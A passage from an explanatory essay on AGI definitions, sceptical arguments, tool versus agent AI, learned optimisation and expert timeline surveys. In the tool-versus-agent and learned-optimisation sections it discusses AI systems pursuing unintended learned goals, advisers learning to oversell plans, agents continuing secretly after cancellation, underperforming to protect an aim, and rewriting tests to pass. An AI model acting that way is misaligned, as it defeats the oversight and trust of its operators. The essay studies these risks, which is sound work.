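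His definition uses three quantities. *Priors* are what the system has built in before it starts on a task. *Experience* is the practice it gets. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on. For a system that reaches a given level of skill, the score on one task is, in outline:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Averaging over a range of tasks gives the system's intelligence for that range. The full version weights the tasks and measures the quantities with algorithmic information theory, roughly by the length of the shortest computer program that could do the task.

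Suppose two systems learn a new card game to the same standard. The game has a difficulty of 1, and both systems start with priors worth 10 units, but one needs 40 units of experience and the other needs 4,990. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives scores of 1/50 and 1/5,000, so the first system is a hundred times as intelligent on this task, although they play equally well. Chollet can therefore accept the *Nature* comment's point about slow and fast learners at chess and still deny that the two players are equally intelligent.

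The definition makes generality a matter of degree. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that a system that learns new skills more efficiently can learn a broader range of them, so greater intelligence is also more general. However, the definition does not require a system to set its own goals, so it could include one that learns every new task quickly but only works on tasks people assign.

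One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence can be reduced to efficiency but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right. A retired doctor who now learns slowly may still reason very well about a patient, and most people would call her intelligent for it.

A more practical reply is that a company can train a model once and run a million copies, whereas a million accountants each have to learn accounting. Even very inefficient training may therefore cost little per user. If AGI means matching what capable people achieve, as it does in most of the forecasts, a system that needs enormous experience to learn could qualify. This reply is weaker for jobs that keep changing than for stable tasks with plenty of examples, because nobody can collect examples of the changes in advance. In those jobs,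 Chollet's objection and the lack of continual learning become the same problem.

Accounting fairly for prior knowledge is also difficult, because people start with some too, through a brain shaped by evolution. Chollet proposes comparing machines with humans on tasks that require only basic knowledge both can have. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle.

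For several years, language models' low scores on these puzzles were good evidence that they could not handle novelty. Most of that evidence is gone, because the best models have nearly solved the first version and improved quickly on the third. But the scores do not show how much the models trained on similar puzzles, so a high score is compatible with low efficiency, and Chollet's definition has held up better than the claim that language models would fail his tests.

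### The intractability theorem

A proof that no one can build human-like AI by learning from data would be a stronger objection, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it, but they claim that finding the right program would take an impossible amount of time or data.

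In one thought experiment, an engineer named Dr Ingenia wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Her program must fit within a fixed size, but she can choose a larger size and try again.

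The standard for success is very low. In a situation *s*, let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B_s* the smaller set that a human might display. A program that picked at random would be right with probability |*B_s*|/|*B*|. If 3 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, that is 0.3 per cent. Dr Ingenia's method only needs a reasonable chance of producing a program *A* that does slightly better:

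Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr Ingenia's problem is intractable, so her method may work in very simple situations but would take far too many steps in realistic ones.

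Their proof is a reduction: it shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine which of two cases holds. Either some efficient program below a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program below that size does meaningfully better than guessing. If certain well-studied problems have no fast solution, as nearly all computer scientists assume, Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

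The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give her the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run her method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

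Dr Ingenia's method should find a program that at least beats guessing if a perfect one exists, and it cannot find one if no program beats guessing. Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so she cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues therefore think it "astronomically unlikely" that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, and they call present systems "decoys". They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building the mind in pieces would not help, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

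Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step. Dr Ingenia set out to learn from human behaviour, but the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, and nobody has shown that they resemble human behaviour. Her method might work well on human behaviour and fail on these strings, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof works only if her method can learn from almost any data, which is far more than she claimed.

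Guerzhoy notes that the proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but researchers had already trained a program to do this by 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to separate dark images from light ones.

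Real data are easier to learn from than arbitrary data because they have structure. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be related. A learning method works when its built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, suit that structure. Convolutional networks learned to classify photographs partly because their design suits images. Working engineers always make assumptions about the class of models, but Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch linguistics magazine, reported that van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

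Someone might repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains parts that no method could learn. Cryptography provides such functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, so perhaps some of what they do is equally hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that the data may include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier, and may also include computer code for the procedure. He does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible.

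The objection succeeds against the main conclusion, but it doesn't affect the finding that no single method can quickly learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The authors are also right that something possible in principle can be impossible in practice, and that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Whether human behaviour has enough of the right structure is a question for experiments. Van Rooij and Guest nonetheless repeat their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper that Radboud University publicised.

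Even if repaired, the theorem would mainly concern whether AI can be human-like. It would show that a machine cannot learn to choose the behaviours a person would choose, but a machine could do an accountant's work without responding to every situation as an accountant does.

### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may keep improving quickly but argue that society will take much longer to change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity. It distinguishes invention, which produces new AI methods; innovation, which turns them into products; adoption, which is a person's or firm's decision to use a product; and diffusion, which is the wider process by which use spreads. Diffusion may require new kinds of organisation, new habits and new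 laws. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a research tool for lawyers that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though failing to modernise it is very expensive. AI may also speed up a part of the work that was not causing the delay. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, the court does not decide the case any sooner. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

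AI companies often cite how many people use their products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after their essay, that giving people access to a new ability does not mean they will use it. OpenAI made its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, available to ChatGPT users in 2024, but almost a year later fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but much of this use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who used it for help with diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024.

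The economic evidence has so far been consistent with their view. In *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who had noted average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Such figures can hide losses in particular groups, such as people looking for a first job, and three or four years is a short time to test a prediction about decades. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes the industry as being in the first five years of a fifty-year process.

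A common reply is that AI might remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. The essay's argument implies that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is in wide use, because developers need to learn from that use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the possibility that a system with superhuman programming skill would develop general abilities, such as planning, that carry over to other work without much feedback. In that case, developers could make several advances while hospitals and law firms were still adopting the first. AI companies can also adopt their own tools far faster than a hospital can. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the remaining limits lie outside the machine, so a better machine cannot remove them. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

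Slow diffusion is compatible with early AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan write that their framework predicts slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because effects on society take time. A laboratory could build a machine that matches people at most cognitive work in 2029, and most offices could look much the same in 2035. The AI Impacts survey questions cover only feasibility, so this argument is no reason to change the surveys' dates. It is a good reason to doubt that mass unemployment would arrive at the same time as AGI. It is less reassuring about misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures.

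### Which predictions have failed

The prediction that has failed most clearly is one LeCun made in 2023 about long answers. A language model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent and permanent, then an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-piece answer would stay correct about 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-piece answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that developers could not fix this without a major redesign.

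The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions turned out to be wrong, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, and an agent that runs its own code sees an error message and tries again. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the instructions, which Google had described as a single prompt, ran to thousands of lines, and that the company had released neither the code nor the records of the run. Even so, they counted the project as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors multiply without limit.

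Narayanan and Kapoor's record is mixed. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion now looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems out-argued debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This does not refute the prediction outright, because giving to charity is not quite acting against one's interests. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that researchers were "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. A year later, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI is still not self-sustaining, but AI does enough of the research at the leading companies that "nowhere close" is hard to defend.

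Other sceptical predictions have held. Marcus said at the start of 2025 that AGI would not arrive that year, and no system in 2025 could do most of the work people do. The economy has not changed abruptly, and models still do not learn permanently from use.

LeCun's claim that scaling alone will not produce human-level AI is much harder to judge, because companies no longer rely on scaling alone. They have added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, long written reasoning, tools, and software that stores notes. A sceptic can say that the need for these additions proves LeCun right, and an optimist can reply that a language model still provides most of the system's ability. If a company adds continual learning next year and the result matches people at most jobs, the two will probably disagree about whether present methods were enough.

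## The view that AI systems are optimising tools, not self-directed agents

On this view, AI companies make tools that score highly on objectives people have chosen. It combines two claims: AI systems are narrow, and they only optimise objectives that come from outside them. Generality and self-direction are separate properties, so either claim could be true without the other. Someone can therefore expect machines to do most cognitive work soon and still deny that anyone is building a self-directed one.

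### Narrow objectives and broad abilities

Johannes Jaeger of the University of Vienna defends both claims in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He wants public debate to focus on "current narrow AI" and describes even a large language model as a program for the one specific task of finding correlations in text to complete phrases.

That is a fair description of the training objective, but training can produce abilities much broader than its objective. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of a translation system. Its one bounded task is to turn text in one language into text in another, but it could do this better with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since people write about all of these.

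Drexler's translator would use its knowledge only to translate. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed out that a language model will attempt almost any task a user describes. The claim that AI systems are narrow therefore holds for image classifiers and route planners but not for large language models, even if their skill is uneven.

### Displaying a plan or carrying it out

The claim about objectives is harder to judge, and one of its best-known versions is a design proposal. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticised a non-profit that assumed advanced AI would be an agent and wanted to make sure the agent's goals were benign. The essay's second objection, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, argues that AGI could be a tool instead.

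Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it, change a setting or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result itself. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, gave answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its best candidates with a score for each instead. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", and that it would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

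One objection is that a program may need new data to score its options well, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that the program could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect. He added that people could stop reviewing a kind of collection once it had proved safe.

A more serious problem is that people may approve plans they do not understand. One commenter on the repost imagined asking a tool for peace on earth. The tool displays "press Enter for achieving peace", someone presses the key, and two years later only crickets are left. A person was in charge throughout, and the tool itself carried out nothing. Similarly, a manager could not check every step of a 200-page plan for reorningising her company. An AGI's plans would be most valuable when people could not have worked them out themselves, but people would also be least able to review those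 plans.

An AI tool may also give slanted advice. Suppose a client follows a piece of advice with probability *p*, and gains *v* if she does and nothing otherwise. If developers train an advisory system to produce good results, its average score is *p* × *v*. A plan worth 20 that she would follow 30 per cent of the time scores 6, while a plan worth 10 that she would follow 90 per cent of the time scores 9. The system therefore learns to recommend the worse plan, or to oversell the better one.

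Drexler suggests scoring the advice on *v* alone, which is its value if the client accepts it. The better plan then scores 20 against 10, and persuasion cannot raise a plan's score. But he expects competition to work against this, because the most popular advisers may be those that tell people what they like to hear.

### General ability from many services

Drexler applied the idea of a tool to general intelligence as a whole. In his model, *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), many systems each do bounded tasks, and together they can eventually do almost anything people want done. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so no one has to list all the tasks in advance. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". He avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent. His model includes agents,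 but as products for particular jobs.

Engineering design seems to need an agent, because a designer has to understand what people want, make plans and explain them. Drexler divides the work as follows:

1. One component talks to the client and turns words and sketches into a rough concept.
2. Another turns the concept into a technical specification and helps refine the aims and constraints.
3. A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, many times over.
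4. A library stores new designs for reuse.
5. Other systems screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones before anyone builds them.

Suppose a mining company wants a quiet pump. The first component of an AI system finds that workers need to be able to talk beside it, the second turns this into a decibel limit, and the third tries thousands of shapes. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler argues that selection for efficiency would also discourage such behaviour, since work unrelated to the task wastes computing time.

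He does not think human control would make these services uncompetitive. In design, finding out what the client wants is part of the job. In war and finance, he expects AI to take over decisions that people are too slow to make, such as launching defensive missiles. Strategy is different because leaders usually have time to choose, and an AI system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options.

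The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already objected to replacing general intelligence with special-purpose software, in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Bostrom argued that a modern economy contains too many tasks to write software for each, and that some would change before programmers had finished. Drexler's service for developing services is an answer to this objection, but it would have to learn about new tasks in every field, so it would need much of the general intelligence that Bostrom thought necessary.

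Drexler has been partly right so far. He expected broad ability to come from combining specialised components, but developers now train one large model and use it for translation, programming and conversation. However, they still give the model bounded jobs, surround it with other software, and sell agents as services.

In a section titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler argues that armies and companies can get what they need without a machine that has open-ended goals of its own. He still thinks that enough people want to create AGI for someone to succeed unless others actively prevent it. He also admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

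### The biological argument

Jaeger makes a much stronger claim, that no program on a digital computer can have goals of its own. He bases it on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

The most important difference is that organisms make themselves, which biologists call *autopoiesis*. A cell makes proteins and fats, some of which form its membrane. The membrane helps maintain the conditions that proteins inside the cell need to fold into their working shapes, and the working proteins make more proteins and fats. If this stops, the cell dies. Continuing to exist is therefore a goal that nobody gave the cell, and a bacterium pursues it when it swims towards food.

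Jaeger also argues that organisms have no separate hardware and software. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run any program, whereas a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them. Finally, he argues that an algorithm works in a "small world", dealing only with problems that its code and data define, such as a position in the board game Go. Organisms live in a "large world", where they have to work out which features of their confusing surroundings matter to their needs.

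An algorithm, by contrast, does no work to keep existing. People can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance. Jaeger concludes that it needs nothing, so it has no goals of its own and always acts on behalf of the people who supplied its objective. He accepts that algorithms can have purposes and that some can choose between tasks without human intervention. He also accepts that programmers can simulate self-producing systems, but he thinks a simulation could not capture everything an organism can do. He notes that current AI does not use such methods.

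Self-maintenance explains how things can be good or bad for an organism, but it is much less clear that pursuing a goal requires it. Jaeger's concession about purposes already allows machines to pursue goals that people assign, so he has to show that a machine's goals could never be its own. He cannot show this from where the goals come from, because an organism's goals have outside origins too. A bacterium swims towards sugar because natural selection produced the mechanism, as Jaeger himself says of well-adapted behaviour in general. If the bacterium's goal can be its own, a machine's goal could be too, even though it came from training.

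Jaeger could reply that finding sugar keeps the bacterium alive, whereas winning at chess does nothing for a chess program. But people also have goals of their own that don't help them survive, such as climbing a dangerous mountain.

Jaeger's "natural agency" is also different from self-direction. It requires no cognition or intention, so bacteria have it, even though a bacterium cannot reconsider whether to look for food. A computer worm, by contrast, may keep copying itself after its author has died. Jaeger would presumably say that the worm still acts on its author's behalf. That may be a sensible way to use the word "agent", but it doesn't make the worm easier to stop. Similarly, an AI system that kept an aim after its operators had withdrawn it, and changed its plans to protect that aim, would be worrying even without a metabolism.

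Jaeger's claims about embodiment and small worlds have held up less well. He wrote that algorithms would rely on people to mediate their effects on the world for the foreseeable future, but an AI agent can now send messages and run code without approval for each step. He also held that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity. Language models often handle ambiguous requests well, though not reliably. Jaeger could call this mimicry, as he does in his title, and he may be right that the models do not understand what they read. But most current definitions of AGI are based only on what a system achieves.

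Jaeger's conclusion about AGI depends partly on his own definition of general intelligence, which includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". A machine that did all human work on request would not qualify. His argument gives good reason to think that current AI is not alive and has nothing at stake in what it does, but it does not show that a machine cannot form lasting goals.

### Being optimised and being an optimiser

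The phrase "optimising tool" can mean either that an optimisation process produced the system or that the system itself searches for ways to reach an objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues separate these meanings in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

An image classifier is their example of a system that is optimised but is not itself an optimiser. During training, a learning algorithm searches for settings of the network's numbers that give few errors. The finished network then labels each photograph with a fixed calculation, without searching. A chess program, by contrast, is an optimiser because it compares thousands of possible moves and plays the one with the highest score.

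Training could also produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and the learning algorithm that produces it the *base optimiser*. They ask when this would happen and what the network's objective would be, since it might differ from the one used in training.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, describes how a system could learn a different behaviour from the one its developers intended. If a system is rewarded whenever it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, training favours going to red objects just as strongly as going to the goal. Developers could not tell which the system had learned until they separated the red object from the goal.

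The example comes from "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), an essay in which Turner argues that people misunderstand what reward does. He is mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In the simplest of them, each step of training changes the network like this:

θ ← θ + α*R* ∇log π(*a*|*s*)

Here θ stands for the network's numbers, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network chooses action *a* in situation *s*. The term ∇log π(*a*|*s*) is the direction in which to change the numbers to make that action more likely. *R* is the reward, and α is a small constant that keeps each change small. The reward therefore controls how strongly training reinforces an action. The formula does not require the network to represent the reward or pursue it.

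Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the result, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later learns accurately how the button works, it has no particular reason to seize it, because its training reinforced tidying rather than thinking about reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people who make this their overriding aim.

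This argument remains in dispute. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern thinks that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition. In 2025 he also acknowledged that language models, unlike his robot, can reason about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because they have learned from human text. Training might therefore reinforce that reasoning from the start.

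The claim that AI systems only optimise objectives set from outside needs correcting. People choose a training objective, but they cannot write it directly into a network. The trained system may pursue the intended objective, something that happened to accompany it in training, reward itself, or nothing. In each case the cause lies outside the system, but the system may still not do what people intended.

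A system with an accidental goal would still not be fully self-directed. A robot that heads for red objects whatever its operators tell it has a goal that no one intended, but it may be unable to question or change that goal.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In the 2016 essay that quotes Bostrom, Gwern argued that tools would not remain tools, because agents are more useful and learn better.

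He points out that a driver who asks Google Maps for directions really wants to be at her destination without having to drive. Leaving a step to a person also limits the speed of the whole process, just as the parts of research that AI does not speed up limit the feedback loop. If a person's supervision takes up half the time needed for each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the speed.

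People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

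A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described a similar progression in his work. He wrote programs to answer questions, and once a program did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned to do this safely through long experience and many errors, but the programs still surprised him.

Gwern argues that a system that acts can obtain the information it most needs to learn. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that people had never played. Similarly, a system that only studied a collection of random robot arm movements could not learn to grip, because the collection would probably contain no successful grips. A robot arm that tries a movement, keeps what worked and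 varies it can gradually improve.

He also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes acting will help. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof is also only about performance, and a hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly worse system that cannot change a prescription.

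The agent products of 2025 and 2026 support the argument about usefulness. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for customers, and a month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs software. Both asked for the user's approval before certain actions, but Claude Code users could turn these requests off. By 2026 companies were using agents for much of their own research and programming. Karnofsky's default picture therefore looks wrong for the leading products, although plenty of AI software still only answers questions.

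The evidence on learning is more mixed. AI companies added reinforcement learning to their language models because it improved the models' reasoning, even in products that only write answers. But the models first gained their broad abilities by predicting text, which involves no action in the world. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

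Neither argument gives companies a reason to build self-directed machines. Someone who wants a website repaired will pay for an agent that chooses its own steps, but not for one that decides the website is not worth repairing. AlphaGo learned by acting, but it still only played Go. Competition therefore pushes companies to turn tools into agents that choose how to do the tasks they are given and, if anything, discourages them from building agents whose aims conflict with the customer's.

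The boundary is less clear when the assigned goal is very open-ended. An agent told to make as much money as possible and left alone for years would have to choose almost every project itself. Long periods without supervision would also give any goal it had accidentally acquired in training more opportunity to affect its actions.

### A non-agentic system by design

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would try to explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. Unlike Karnofsky, who thought programmers could simply leave out the instruction to act, they think agency might emerge in powerful tools anyway, so they propose several measures to reduce that risk.

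One measure is to train a system on a fixed objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. YouTube's recommendation system shows why this might help. According to Gwern, YouTube switched from predicting the next video to a reinforcement-learning method that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. Its lead author said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". A system trained this way can raise its score by changing people. Developers can prevent this by scoring the system on how well it explains a fixed set of records, which stay the same whatever it does.

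Another measure is to ask only counterfactual questions, which concern what would happen under conditions that may not hold. Suppose a bank asks an AI system whether customers will withdraw their savings next week. If the bank publishes a forecast of mass withdrawals, worried customers may make it come true. A system scored on accuracy could learn to favour such self-fulfilling forecasts, a danger that a commenter on Karnofsky's post raised in 2012. The bank could instead ask what customers would do if no one ever saw the forecast, so that influencing them would not make the answer more accurate.

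Bengio and colleagues want researchers to use the system to help build even more intelligent AI, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. If the measures work, a machine could have very broad scientific knowledge without goals of its own, and high intelligence would not require agency.

The proposal does not remove the commercial pressure that Gwern describes. A user could ask a Scientist AI which action would best serve some goal, have other software carry it out, report the result and ask again. The whole arrangement would be an agent even though the Scientist AI itself was not. The non-agentic route is therefore possible only if developers or governments choose it and prevent this kind of use. Bengio and colleagues urge both to invest in it.

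### How to tell a tool from a self-directed agent

A company's description of its product is weak evidence of whether the product is a tool, a delegated agent or a self-directed agent, because all three can produce the same useful work. They should behave differently when their instructions change or run out.

| Situation | Tool or delegated agent | Self-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| The operator cancels the task | Stops | May continue, openly or secretly |
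| The operator assigns no task | Does nothing | Starts a project and returns to it later |
| Operators assign many unrelated tasks | Its aims change with the tasks | The same unassigned aim keeps appearing |
| An unassigned aim conflicts with the task | Has no such aim, so completes the task | May do the task worse to protect the aim |
| Its circumstances change | Changes its plans but keeps the assigned goal | May also reconsider the goal |

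Each of these observations could have a more ordinary explanation. An agent that continues after a cancellation may not have processed the message. One that starts a project when left alone may be following its developer's general instruction to be helpful. To rule these out, researchers would need to see all of the agent's instructions and repeat the test with clearer ones.

It is especially hard to tell whether a language model is an agent because it can imitate one. Gwern was struck that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do this after learning only to predict text. A model that writes that it wants to be free may be continuing a familiar story. Researchers can change the names, setting and wording to see whether the aim still appears. If it appears only when the conversation resembles science fiction, it is probably part of a role.

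Turner would test whether a system pursues reward by looking at whether it chooses reward without the completed task or the completed task without reward. A system that reliably chooses the reward is a "reward optimizer" in his sense, even if researchers cannot find any representation of reward inside it. Turner argues in a follow-up essay that cheating is weaker evidence. An agent that rewrites a test to pass it may be pursuing reward or repeating a trick that worked during training.

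## Forecasts of when it will arrive

Forecasts published in 2026 for the arrival of general AI range from 2027 to the end of the century. The forecasters disagree about the technology, but they also answered different questions, and a question's wording alone can change the forecast by decades. Most of the dates come from surveys of AI researchers, a standing panel of experts and experienced forecasters, or a small group that models the automation of AI research.

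### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She kept the questions nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so differences in the answers reflect changes in researchers' opinions or in who was surveyed more than changes in wording.

For the latest round, her team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied and that the team analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

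In the 2016 survey, researchers' combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) would arrive by 2061. The date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If researchers had kept to 2061, it would have fallen to 37.

The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date researchers forecast for full automation of labour also moved then, from 2164 to 2116. In the 2024 survey it was 2098.

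### From many answers to one date

Some respondents gave the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by certain years, while others gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach certain levels, such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's few answers to estimate that person's probability for every other year, then averaged the curves year by year. The published date, 2042, is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent, so no single researcher need have given it.

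Suppose there are only three respondents:

| Respondent | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Chloe | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Average | 23% | 47% | 57% |

The average of the three curves passes 50 per cent in about 2043. Ana's own 50 per cent date is 2030 and Ben's is 2040. If Chloe's is 2100, the average of the three dates is 2057. If Chloe changes her date to 2300 and her chances for 2040 and 2050 fall to zero, the average of the dates jumps to 2123, but the average curve still passes 50 per cent in about 2044. Averaging the curves therefore stops a few people with extremely late dates from dominating the result.

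The combined curve also doesn't show how much researchers disagreed. In the 2023 survey, it put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10 per cent. Most researchers might have given that estimate, or a small minority might have thought HLMI was almost certain by then while everyone else ruled it out.

Grace and colleagues fit gamma distributions to the answers. The cumulative probability of these curves always approaches 100 per cent over time, so they cannot represent a researcher who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that HLMI will never arrive. Different curves, or a different way of combining them, could produce a different date from the same answers. Adamczewski (2024) examines how to analyse the answers in the report *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

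### Why two similar questions differ by 56 years

The 2024 survey puts full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI, although it should be feasible no later than HLMI because every occupation consists of tasks. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, but they think the different definitions and wordings may contribute.

The survey assigns questions at random, so cautious researchers were no more likely to receive one question than the other. Chance differences between respondents are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, most of which must come from the questions themselves.

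Some respondents may have been thinking about adoption rather than feasibility. The order of the questions may also have affected their answers. Before people answered the question about full automation, they estimated when machines could take over particular jobs, such as AI researcher. That may have led them to think of the hardest jobs to automate, and full automation is possible only once every job can be automated. If 20 such jobs each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being automatable by 2050, the chance that all 20 would be is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

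The same reasoning applies to HLMI, which arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task. Respondents who think about "every task" in general terms may forget this and picture a machine that is very good at most things. If so, 2042 is too early for HLMI as the survey defines it. If respondents were instead thinking about adoption, 2098 is too late for full automation. Nobody has established how much each mistake contributes to the gap between the dates, so the two should be quoted together.

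The direction of change is more dependable. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and the gap between them shrank from more than a century in 2022 to 56 years.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

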